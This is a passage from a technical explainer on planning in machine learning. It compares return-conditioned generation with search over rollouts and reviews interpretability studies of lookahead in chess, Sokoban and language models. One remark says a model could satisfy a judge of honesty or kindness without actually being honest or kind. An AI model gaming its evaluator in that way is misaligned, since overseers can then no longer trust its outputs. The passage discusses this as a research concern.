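Here $\pi(x)$ is the model's ordinary probability for the token given the text so far, $\hat r(y)$ is how far a combination's score is above or below the average, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. As in Decision Diffuser, the bracket isolates the effect of asking for $y$. The sum pushes the text towards combinations that score well and away from ones that score badly.

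Peysakhovich and Berman tested this on molecules, which a small language model wrote as strings of letters and symbols. When they asked for specific properties, a single attempt matched more than 95% of them on average. They then chose 24 reward functions from 50 that the language model Claude Opus had generated. On average, asking directly for the ideal combination worked better than their method. In four cases asking directly did worse, because the ideal required one property to be high and another low when the two usually rise together, and the training data contained few such molecules. Their method avoids requesting a single rare combination. Its gains were similar to those from many steps of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't require retraining for each new trade-off.

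The same difficulty could arise with values. If blunt answers in the training text are rarely kind, a model asked to be as blunt and as kind as possible has seen few examples of that combination. We can't infer from the molecule results how well a language model would handle the request. Software can calculate a molecule's properties exactly, both to label the training data and to check the result. Labelling and checking for honesty or kindness depend on someone's judgement, and a model could satisfy the judge without being honest or kind.

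## How does conditioning differ from search over rollouts?

Conditioning does most of its computation during training and produces a typical plan that meets the target. Search compares candidate plans at decision time and returns the highest-scoring one. It can find better plans than conditioning, but it takes longer and is more likely to choose a plan that scores well only because the model is wrong. Several recent planners combine the two by searching among plans from a generative model, with large gains on some hard tasks.

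### Three search methods

For someone planning a walk with a map, random shooting works like this:

1. Write down a random list of turns.
2. Trace the walk on the map from the current junction.
3. Score it, for instance by the number of blocks to the museum.
4. Repeat many times and keep the list with the best score.

Good lists of actions may be rare, so random sampling can miss them. If the only route takes ten correct turns with two options at each, one random list in 1,024 is right, and we need about 3,000 lists for a 95% chance of including it. The cross-entropy method improves the lists in rounds by keeping the best few, fitting a simple distribution to them, and drawing the next batch from that distribution.

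Model-predictive control (MPC) is a way of using such a search while acting. At each step $t$, the planner looks for the sequence of $H$ actions that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r_{t+h} + \gamma^H V(s_{t+H})\right]$$

where $V$ here estimates the return still available when the plan ends. The planner carries out only the first action, observes the new state, and searches again. Replanning limits the damage from bad predictions, because every plan starts from a real state. Diffuser replans in the same way, but it generates its plan instead of searching for one.

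Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of possible futures in rounds of four steps:

1. **Selection:** follow the tree down from the current state until you reach a point with untried options.
2. **Expansion:** add one of those options to the tree.
3. **Simulation:** continue quickly from there to the end, for instance with random moves, and score the result.
4. **Backpropagation:** use the score to update the average of every branch on the path.

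A common rule for selection picks the branch $j$ with the highest value of

$$V_j + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N_j}}$$

where $V_j$ is the branch's average score, $N_j$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of tries at that junction. Suppose the search has turned left 4 times with an average score of 0.25, and right 16 times with an average of 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, left gets 1.12 and right gets 0.93. The search tries left again, although right looks better so far, because it knows less about left.

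### What each method needs and what it returns

Search requires new computation for each decision. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* reports that TD-MPC2, a planner that searches with a learned model, took 36 milliseconds to choose an action when it looked eight steps ahead, compared with 0.06 milliseconds for a trained policy that maps states directly to actions. The extra time can improve the plan if the model is accurate enough to distinguish good candidates from bad ones, but a return-conditioned policy has no comparable way to use extra time.

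The methods also need different information. Search needs the dynamics and the rewards, and where people already know these, as in chess, it needs no data. A conditioned model needs records in which the target occurs, or at least records similar enough for the network to generalise from, but it doesn't need a separate dynamics model or a search procedure.

A one-step world model feeds each prediction into the next, so errors can build up. If each step has a 1% chance of producing an impossible state, about 37% of 100-step rollouts stay realistic. Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, compared 100-step predictions of a simulated walking body. The one-step model drifted into physically implausible movements, while their Trajectory Transformer, which predicts from the whole sequence so far, produced movements that looked just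 like real ones. Trajectory Transformer also predicts in order, so the comparison shows that errors needn't build up quickly in a sequential model. A diffusion planner generates all the steps together, so it doesn't feed errors from one step into the next, but its plan can still be wrong, for example by cutting through a wall.

We can give a search a new goal just by changing the score, and any score we can calculate will do, but a model that conditions on labels can only take the kinds of label it was trained on. Diffuser is more flexible because its weight $h(\tau)$ is separate from the model, but guidance by gradients works well only if the score changes smoothly and leads towards the best plans.

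Jeon, Min and Park (2025), in *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, tested goals that break these conditions. In one set of mazes, the planner had to pass a piece of gold on the way to its destination, guided only by a measure of distance to the gold. Diffuser with gradient guidance scored 6.8 on average. Drawing many guided plans and keeping the best raised the score to 21.1, and the tree-guided planner scored 43.7. The tree-guided planner first generates a varied set of plans by pushing them away from each other. It then picks a random point on each plan, adds noise to everything after that point, and denoises it again with guidance. The varied plans give the guidance more starting points, so it is less likely to get stuck. In another test, a robot arm had to place blocks where the reward had a broad, low peak and a narrow, high one. Choosing the best of many plans scored 35.7, and the tree-guided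 planner scored 66.8. On ordinary block-placing tasks, where the reward pointed straight to the target, the difference was small (45.6 and 49.1).

Finally, search looks for the best plan, while conditioning samples from all the plans that succeed. This is why the model conditioned on reaching the museum takes the short lane only 19% of the time. Drawing ten walks from it and keeping the shortest raises the chance of getting the lane to $1 - (21/26)^{10}$, or 88%, but that is already a small search.

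The conditioned distribution as a whole is the best compromise between high return and staying close to the behavior the model learned, but a single plan sampled from it may not be the best by any measure.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Millidge describes the contrast as one between direct and amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser works out an answer for the situation it is in. Given a state $s$ and a score $J$, it computes

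$$a^* = \arg\max_a J(s, a)$$

An amortised optimiser instead learns a function $f_\phi$ from situations to answers. Training uses examples of situations $s_i$ with good answers $a_i$, and looks for the parameters

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i L(a_i, f_\phi(s_i))$$

where $L$ measures the error. In a new situation the answer is simply $f_{\phi^*}(s)$. "Amortised" means that the cost of training is spread over all the later uses.

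Direct and amortised optimisers would behave differently even with unlimited computation. The direct optimiser would find the plan with the highest score, while the amortised one would reproduce the pattern of answers in its data, including the mediocre ones. Millidge therefore expects amortised systems to stay close to familiar behaviour, with bad generalisation as the main danger. More computation could lead a direct optimiser to plans unlike anything it has done before. This argument depends on the source of the data, because a model trained on the results of a powerful search would learn that search's strange plans too. A network might also learn to do some kind of search internally.

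*Control as Hybrid Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) combines conditioning and search. It treats a policy as amortised inference and planning as iterative inference, which improves the answer to one problem over several rounds. At each step, a policy network and a learned world model propose a sequence of actions. A search similar to MPPI then refines the sequence, and the system carries out the first action.

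In a simple test, an agent had to reach a goal through a small hole in a wall. Early in training, the policy was very uncertain, so the search determined the plan. By the end of training, the search hardly changed the policy's first guess. On a simulated running robot, combining the policy with search beat using either alone, though Tschantz and colleagues note that their search scored lower than in earlier studies. Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), points out that such a system could use extra computation only where it is most needed. *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning*, which combines diffusion with tree search, still lists when to search as an open problem.

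Diffusion sampling falls between direct and amortised optimisation. Training fixes the network's weights in advance, but sampling refines one plan over many rounds, much as a direct optimiser would. Extra rounds of search can keep raising the score, whereas extra rounds of unguided diffusion only bring the sample closer to the distribution the network has learned, and the gains soon level off.

With guidance from a return predictor, each round also moves the plan towards a higher predicted return. The stronger the guidance, the more sampling resembles ordinary optimisation.

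### How far does conditioning protect against model errors?

Suppose the visitor's map has a misprint that shows a passage through a solid building, making the museum seem only three blocks away. A search for the shortest route will choose the passage. A model trained on recorded walks is unlikely to suggest it, since nobody has walked through the building.

If a planner can choose any actions to maximise a learned model's predicted reward, it may find actions for which the prediction is badly wrong. Janner and colleagues compare this mistake to adversarial examples, inputs constructed to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Trajectory Transformer draws its actions from the same model that predicts the states, so it mostly considers actions like those in the data. The survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) similarly argues that training on whole sequences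 keeps Decision Transformer close to the recorded behaviour.

We can calculate a limit on how much conditioning raises the risk. Let "bad" stand for any kind of plan that we want to avoid, such as one that exploits an error in the model. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{target}) = \frac{P(\text{bad and target})}{P(\text{target})} \le \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{target})}$$

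The inequality holds because generating a bad plan that meets the target can't be more probable than generating a bad plan. If the unconditioned model generates a bad plan 1 time in 100,000 and meets the target 1 time in 100, then at most 1 in 1,000 of the conditioned plans is bad. But if the target is as rare as the bad plans, the bound is 1, so it doesn't limit the share of conditioned plans that are bad.

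This protection is therefore weakest when we ask for something exceptional. In an extreme case, Chen and colleagues used targets at five times the highest return in the data. The bound also helps little if bad plans are already common, like the posts that recommend the park with the locked gate. And it applies to exact conditioning, which a trained network only approximates.

A search can have similar protection if it draws its candidates from the same model. Among $N$ independent samples, the probability that at least one is bad is at most $N \times P(\text{bad})$. If $P(\text{bad})$ is 1 in 100,000, this bound is again 1 in 1,000 for 100 samples. With 100,000 samples, the actual probability is about 63%, and the search will choose the bad plan if the model's error gives it the highest score. Conditioning is only one way to get this protection, which comes from drawing plausible plans and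 not selecting among them too strongly.

Strong guidance can remove the protection even when the target is fairly common. Suppose 2% of the plans are good, and the model gives each of these a probability of 0.5 of meeting the target. One plan in 100,000 is bad but fools the model into giving it a probability of 1. All the others get zero. With a guidance weight of $\omega$, each plan's probability is multiplied by $p(y \mid \tau)^\omega$ before rescaling:

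| Guidance weight $\omega$ | Total for good plans | Total for bad plans | Share of bad plans after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.000625 | 0.00001 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.0000195 | 0.00001 | 34% |

The bad plan gains because the model is more confident about it than about any good plan. Decision Diffuser's weights of 1.2 to 1.8 would keep the share below 0.2% in this example.

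Gradient guidance can also push a plan outside the range of the data. Jeon and colleagues prove this for a simplified case where the score has two peaks, a narrow one among realistic plans and a broad one among unrealistic plans. Guided sampling ends up at the unrealistic peak if it starts from pure noise, but reaches the realistic peak, where the best plans are, if it starts from an unguided plan with a little noise added.

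Experiments with Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion (MCTD) also suggest that guidance can be too strong. The planner solved every task in a giant maze when it could choose guidance strengths from 0 to 2. It succeeded 74% of the time with only strong settings, from 4 to 8, and 54% of the time with weak guidance. It again solved every task when it could choose from 0.1 to 100, apparently because the search could reject the plans that the extreme settings produced.

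### Searching over generated plans

Diffuser brought no benefit as a dynamics model inside MPPI, whose random proposals were unlike Diffuser's training data. More successful hybrids use the generative model to propose plans as well as to predict their outcomes.

Trajectory Transformer is an early example. It breaks each state and action into separate numbers and turns each number into a token. A robot with 17 numbers in its state and 6 in its action needs 25 tokens per step, including one for the reward and one for the return-to-go. The model can plan by conditioning if the goal state comes first in the sequence. To plan for reward, it uses beam search, a method from language processing:

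1. Generate several probable next steps for each partial plan.
2. Add the predicted rewards so far to the predicted return-to-go.
3. Keep the partial plans with the highest totals, and repeat until the plans are long enough.
4. Carry out the first action of the best plan, then plan again.

The predicted return-to-go reflects what the recorded behaviour achieved, which may be well below what is possible. Janner and colleagues found it good enough to guide the search in many tasks, but in the hardest tasks, where rewards were rare, they needed better value estimates from dynamic programming. Their results were competitive with the best methods available in 2021 for learning from recorded data.

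Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion (MCTD) searches during denoising. It divides a plan into a few long sections, such as five for a 500-step plan, and denoises the early sections first. Each node in the search tree is one of these sections, and the branches differ in how strongly guidance pushes towards the goal. To evaluate a new section, MCTD quickly completes the rest of the plan by skipping most of the denoising steps, then scores the whole plan. Monte Carlo tree search normally needs a dynamics model for this simulation, but MCTD uses the diffusion model instead.

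The table shows results for the giant mazes in OGBench. The times come from Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion*, who introduced a faster version called Fast-MCTD:

| Planner | Point: success | Point: planning time | Four-legged robot: success | Four-legged robot: planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 0% | 6.4 s | 0% | 6.5 s |
| Diffuser, best of many plans | 4% | – | 4% | – |
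| Diffusion Forcing | 50% | 45.6 s | 24% | 67.0 s |
| MCTD | 100% | 264 s | 94% | 215 s |
| Fast-MCTD | 100% | 2.4 s | 90% | 2.5 s |

Drawing many complete plans and choosing among them hardly helped, though it used about as many denoising steps as MCTD. Lu and colleagues had found that choosing among unguided plans worked very well in simpler mazes. The results probably differ because complete plans through a giant maze are almost never good. A tree search can keep a good beginning and try other continuations, but it also has to be able to go back on earlier choices. A greedy version, which committed to the best-looking section each time, never solved the giant maze, even with 20 options per section instead of 5.

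The order of denoising mattered as much as the search. Without the rule that early sections are denoised first, MCTD's success rate in the giant point maze fell from 100% to 18%. Part of MCTD's lead may also be due to a weak baseline. Diffuser averaged 34% over the three point mazes in these tests, but 95% in tests by Oh and colleagues, who also used OGBench mazes.

Search was less effective when a robot arm had to move several cubes. MCTD succeeded with two cubes only 22% of the time, because it mixed up the cubes' movements within a single plan. Periodic replanning raised the success rate to 50%.

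The computation MCTD needs can grow exponentially with the number of sections. With five options per section, five sections give 3,125 combinations and ten give almost 10 million. MCTD searches only some of them, but it still took over four minutes to plan in the giant point maze. Fast-MCTD explores many branches at once and discourages duplication among them. It also plans with widely spaced states, which leaves fewer and shorter sections to denoise. But in the large point maze it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 98% for MCTD. A version with the parallel search but not the wide spacing succeeded 100% of the time and took 7 seconds, so the wide spacing seems to be responsible for the loss.

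Yoon, Cho and Ahn (2025), in *Compositional Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for Extendable Planning*, used search to make plans much longer than those in the training data. They trained on trajectories of about 100 steps and tested on mazes that could take up to 1,000 steps. Each node in their search tree is a complete short plan, and the search joins these plans end to end. This method worked well in the large maze but never solved the giant point maze, where there were too many combinations of plans.

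Another version planned routes between landmarks throughout the maze in advance and stored them as a graph. Given a start and a goal, it only had to connect each to nearby landmarks and find the shortest path through the graph. It solved every task in the giant point maze, taking about 37 seconds per task. The best competing method, a planner that had learned to join short trajectories without a search, had a 68% success rate.

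The stored graph is a form of amortised optimisation, since one large computation serves many later decisions. It is worthwhile only if the planner returns to the same environment often enough. It was also less useful in mazes that the planner saw only as images, where good landmarks were hard to identify. In the large image-based maze, the planner succeeded 48% of the time with the stored graph and 54% with ordinary search.

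Generative Trajectory Planning (GTP), from October 2026, also improves its generative model with the results of its searches. A diffusion model proposes sequences of actions, and a beam search scores them with learned dynamics, reward and value models. GTP keeps the best sequences, fixes their first action, and varies the later actions by adding some noise and denoising them again. It then scores the new sequences, fixes another action, and repeats the process. The diffusion model is then trained on the best plans.

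The GTP paper compares its method with a search that uses the same dynamics and value models but draws its proposals from a simple Gaussian distribution. When a robot had to push a T-shaped block into place using camera images, GTP succeeded 99% of the time and the Gaussian version 33%. On a simulated two-legged walker, GTP's return was 5,546, compared with 288 for the Gaussian version. Choosing the best of a single batch of diffusion samples, without repeated refinement, gave 3,177. Both the generative proposals and the search therefore contributed to GTP's performance.

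On a simulated running robot, performance improved as the plan grew from one step to four, then declined with longer plans because the dynamics model was not accurate enough that far ahead. GTP uses five dynamics models to reduce the effect of errors, and replacing them with one cut the walker's return to 1,998.

On a four-legged robot, GTP at first did poorly because it favoured plans that looked good to any one of the five models. Scoring plans more pessimistically fixed this. The generative model had not prevented the search from exploiting errors, and there is a reason to expect its protection to weaken with training. In an idealised analysis with a fixed score $J$ and temperature $\lambda$, the distribution over plans after $n$ rounds of training is

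$$p_n(\tau) \propto p_0(\tau)\exp\left(\frac{n J(\tau)}{\lambda}\right)$$

This is the compromise between return and habit with a temperature of $\lambda/n$. As $n$ grows, the original habits matter less, and the model concentrates on the highest-scoring plans, including any that were scored too high by mistake. In practice, GTP keeps collecting experience and retraining its other models, so it can correct some of these mistakes.

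GTP took 34 milliseconds to choose an action when planning eight steps ahead, about the same as TD-MPC2. Training was much slower, at 157 milliseconds per update compared with 4, but reusing each set of plans for ten updates reduced this to 19 milliseconds without harming performance. After training on a task where a robot arm picks up an object and places it elsewhere, the diffusion model also worked without the search. A single sample took 8.6 milliseconds and succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 98% for the full planner. This test used the task the model was trained on, so a new kind of goal might still require the search.

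## Can a model look ahead without writing out rollouts?

After training on the results of its own searches, GTP's diffusion model could plan one task without searching. Its network may have learned to go straight from a situation to a good plan, or to work out later steps internally. We can't tell which from the plans alone. Researchers have looked inside other networks and found that some do compute future moves before choosing the present one, although their programs contain no rollouts. The evidence is good for one chess network and for a network that plays a box-pushing game, but more mixed for language models.

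### How to test for lookahead

We say a network looks ahead if it represents a later state or action and changing that representation changes what it chooses now.

Suppose a network directs visitors to the museum one turn at a time and outputs "right" at the first junction. It may have computed that the lane leads to the museum, or it may only have learned that people who reached the museum usually turned right there.

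One test is to check whether the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, contain information about the route ahead. We record the activations at the first junction of many walks and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them which route each walk will take. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain this information, but the network might not use it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's later outputs, but the model doesn't need to plan to produce them.

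We have to change the network's activations to find out whether it uses the information. If we replace the "lane" activations with the "bridge" activations, the network should turn left, because the bridge route starts on the left. If we replace them with the "hill" activations, it should still turn right, then climb the hill at the next junction. Without the hill test, we couldn't rule out that the activations we took for "lane" just mean "turn right".

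*Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes the same distinction for rhyming poems. It calls a representation "planning-compatible" if a probe can read the coming rhyme from it much better than from elsewhere in the network, and "causally active" only if swapping it changes the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen add that, for text, the representation must also shape the words that lead up to the planned one. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but that alone doesn't meet this condition, because the model would write "is" next anyway.

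A network can look ahead along a single line of moves, but search also requires comparing alternative lines.

### Grandmaster chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to play chess without searching. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a chess program that searches, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15 billion estimates, which would have taken one machine 8,864 days to compute. The transformer learned to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, the system evaluates each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

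They tested it on 10,000 puzzles, alongside AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which combine neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search:

| System | Puzzles solved without search | Puzzles solved with search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 95.4% | – |
| AlphaZero (policy network) | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero (policy network) | 88.6% | 99.6% |

The transformer also reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. In these games, when the transformer and Stockfish both rated all of the transformer's top five moves as almost certain to win, Stockfish chose among them.

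Memorised answers can't explain the puzzle results, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. But the network could be relying on one-step heuristics, such as scoring a move highly because it exposes the enemy king, without representing what happens next. The results also don't show search inside the network, because it scores each move separately and the program then compares the moves.

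### Future moves inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined the activations of Leela's policy network, which takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. They ran it without its usual tree search. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for a future move in the activations of the square where the piece would land.

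They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not, which makes simple heuristics a less likely explanation. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player makes a follow-up move. The main test, activation patching, works like this:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the correct first move.
2. Make a small change to the board that alters Leela's choice but hardly affects the weaker network. Run Leela on the altered board and save its activations.
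3. Run the original puzzle again, replacing the activations on one square in one layer with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the probability of the correct first move falls.

Replacing the activations on the follow-up move's square in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's square, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to only 37%. A probe identified the follow-up move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

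Jenner and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carries information from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.

A memorised answer or a one-step heuristic wouldn't explain why the follow-up square matters so much, so the study is good evidence of lookahead, but only in difficult puzzles that Leela solves. It also followed just one line of play, so it didn't test for search.

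Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, though seven seemed close to the limit. The same attention head handled similar patterns of moves at different distances, which suggests a general mechanism instead of a separate rule for each distance.

Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which Leela gave about equal probability to two good lines of play. Disrupting the follow-up square of one line often made the first move of the other more likely, as we would expect if the network compares the two lines. However, Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

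*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a newer Leela network's activations into features, each of which responds to something specific, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. It compares the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. The overlap was only 7%, and fell to 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. Leela therefore seems to evaluate candidate moves in parallel, whereas a tree search tries them in turn. The low overlap isn't by itself evidence of lookahead, because two sets of one-step heuristics could overlap just as little.

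### Finding the right move and playing another

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose a bad move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each layer of Leela straight to its output stage to see which move it would play if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move.

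The lookahead mechanism worked much as usual in these puzzles. Probes still identified the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved, and interfering with the mechanism still lowered the probability of the winning move. But most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

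They attribute this to the last layers applying a preference for safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. This resembles a conditioned model's tendency toward habitual actions. The training objective doesn't seem to be the cause, because Leela learns to match the results of a tree search, and that search put an average of 93.1% of the weight on the winning move in these puzzles.

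### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. It can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward alone, with no separate world model.

Researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter that square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. When drawn on the board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

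Next they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. Bush and colleagues changed its activations to represent the squares on that route as ones it would never use, and to represent a first step along the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. The control used random changes of the same size:

| Layer changed | Agent's own path | Control | Path of a box | Control |
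|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Part of the effect could come from the nudge at the start of the long route. But in the examples shown, the whole decoded plan switched to the long route, which a one-step heuristic wouldn't explain. Memorised solutions are also an unlikely explanation, because the agent formed plans in unfamiliar kinds of level, such as ones with extra boxes.

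Bush and colleagues also observed the agent extending several paths at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It sometimes dropped a blocked route for a longer one that worked. This looks like search over alternatives, but the evidence for search comes from individual examples and is weaker than the evidence that the plans affect behaviour.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

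In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line that ends in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ends in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". When they inserted an unrelated word as the planned rhyme in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

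The model had neither memorised these lines nor improvised them one word at a time. It also represented two possible endings at once, though this doesn't show that it worked out and compared a line for each. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some plans.

Other language models give weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of five sizes on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". Removing the features for the planned word made correct choices of "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many of the errors. Neither change had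 much effect when the right answer was "a", the more common word, so the plan seems to matter mainly when the model has to produce the less common word.

They also tested whether "accountant" features promote the word "an" directly. When they froze the network's other features, strengthening the "accountant" features no longer reliably promoted "an", so the effect depends on intermediate steps.

The Qwen models planned much less when writing couplets. The larger ones produced a rhyme more than half the time and often identified a rhyming word in advance, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that this word influenced the words before it. A successful rhyme is therefore not evidence that the model planned the line.

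*What's the plan?* (2026) reports that changing activations at the line break can change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B. We therefore can't assume that one language model looks ahead because another does. All these open models are small by 2026 standards, and planning increased with size in Hanna and Ameisen's tests, so larger models may plan better.

### How the number of layers limits lookahead

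A transformer with 15 layers computes in 15 rounds, each using the results of the round before. Suppose it starts at the museum, and each layer marks every junction one block from those already marked. After 15 layers, it has marked every junction within 15 blocks of the museum, so it can't guide a visitor who is 16 blocks away.

A larger network could get further by working on all pairs of junctions at once. Its first layer finds the pairs one block apart, the second joins these into two-block connections, the third joins those into four-block ones, and so on. Fifteen layers could then cover 16,384 blocks, but the network would need to store a result for every pair. The number of layers therefore limits how many computation steps can run in sequence, and that number can be much smaller than the number of blocks in the plan.

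The chess results show a gradual decline with distance instead of a sharp cut-off. Lin and colleagues tested their Leela network without search on puzzles that end in checkmate:

| Player's moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |

Longer puzzles may also be harder for other reasons, so the table doesn't measure the effect of depth alone. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The deeper networks had to be narrower, which may have cancelled out the benefit of extra rounds.

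Recurrence relaxes the limit by reusing the same layers. The Sokoban network passes its activations through three layers three times before each action, which gives nine rounds, and it carries its internal state to the next action. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, which added 45 rounds. The plan the probes read from the network became steadily more accurate during the wait.

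A generative model can also perform more rounds of calculation by taking its own output as input. A diffusion planner runs its whole network on each new draft of the plan, so 20 passes through a 15-layer network give 300 sequential rounds. The draft must hold any intermediate results, because the network keeps nothing else between passes. A language model takes each word it has written as input, so written reasoning can extend its calculation. Drawing many independent samples gives more plans to choose from but doesn't lengthen the calculation behind any of them.

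### A procedure without rollouts

Decision Transformer works without rollouts in the sense that the program running it never sends candidate actions through a world model and compares the results, which can be checked by reading the code. Leela's policy network doesn't do this either when run on its own, yet it represents its follow-up move. So to claim that a network computes no future internally, we would need evidence about its mechanism.

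That evidence is hard to get, because researchers can only test for the representations they think of. Even in Leela, Cruz could read the opponent's replies with a probe but found no clear effect from changing them. Results also may not carry over between training methods. Leela and the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues built learned from the results of searches, and the Sokoban network learned from reward. None of these studies examined a return-conditioned policy trained on ordinary recorded behaviour.

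Diffuser meets the test for lookahead by design. Its draft plan explicitly includes later states, and replacing the last one with a different goal changes the first step. It plans "without rollouts" only in the sense that it doesn't generate the future one step at a time.

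## When does conditioning on success mistake luck for skill?

A plan that includes later states assumes particular chance outcomes as well as particular actions. Conditioning on success makes both good luck and good choices more likely in the plan, but the planner can repeat only the choices. Conditioning therefore overrates risky actions when luck explains much of the success in the data, and more data of the same kind doesn't fix this. Conditioning on average returns instead of actual ones removes most of this error. It doesn't remove the related error that arises when the people who produced the data knew something missing from the model's inputs.

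### The gamble

*You Can't Count on Luck*, by Paster, McIlraith and Ba, illustrates the problem using a single choice among three actions that are equally common in the data. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One gamble gives 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average reward down to −2.5. The other gamble never gives exactly 1.

If we ask for a return of 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{safe} \mid 1) = \frac{\tfrac13 \times 1}{\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12} = \frac23$$

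The policy takes the first gamble the rest of the time, so it earns an average of

$$\tfrac23 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

The policy could have earned 1 by always taking the safe action. Conditioning on earning 1 filters out the trajectories where the gamble lost, so every gamble that remains is a win. A larger dataset would contain the same proportions, so the policy would still gamble a third of the time.

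Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, describes the error as confusing the distribution of states in successful trajectories with the distribution of states a policy reaches by imitating them. The successful trajectories reached their states partly through lucky draws from the environment, and the imitating policy "cannot re-create the luck". The two distributions are the same in a deterministic environment. In a stochastic one, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), conditioning on a high return favours actions with a high upper tail of returns rather than a high average.

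### Which targets can a policy reach reliably?

Paster and colleagues prove a theorem about this. Suppose the policy has learned the conditioned action probabilities perfectly, and the target $z$ sometimes occurs in the data. The theorem states that the policy always achieves $z$ if and only if

$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z)$$

In words, given everything that has happened so far, learning that the trajectory will meet the target must not change the probabilities of what the environment does next. A return of 1 fails this test because it implies that the gamble paid off. The policy must also take the whole history as input. Paster and colleagues added this condition to the theorem after another group found a counterexample to an earlier version.

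The repairs rely on the "if" half of the theorem, but the "only if" half is too strong. Suppose a random detour puts the visitor on one of two streets with equal probability, and each street has one turn that leads to the museum. In the records, 90% of walkers on the first street took that turn, but only 10% on the second. Knowing that someone arrived makes the first street nine times as likely as the second, so the target carries information about chance. Yet the conditioned policy always arrives, because the museum can be reached from either street and the policy takes the correct turn on both.

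### Conditioning on average returns

Paster and colleagues' own method, ESPER, replaces each trajectory's return with the average return of similar trajectories:

1. Sort the trajectories into clusters, so that a trajectory's cluster helps to predict its actions but not the environment's responses.
2. Calculate the average return in each cluster.
3. Train a return-conditioned policy as usual, with these averages as labels.

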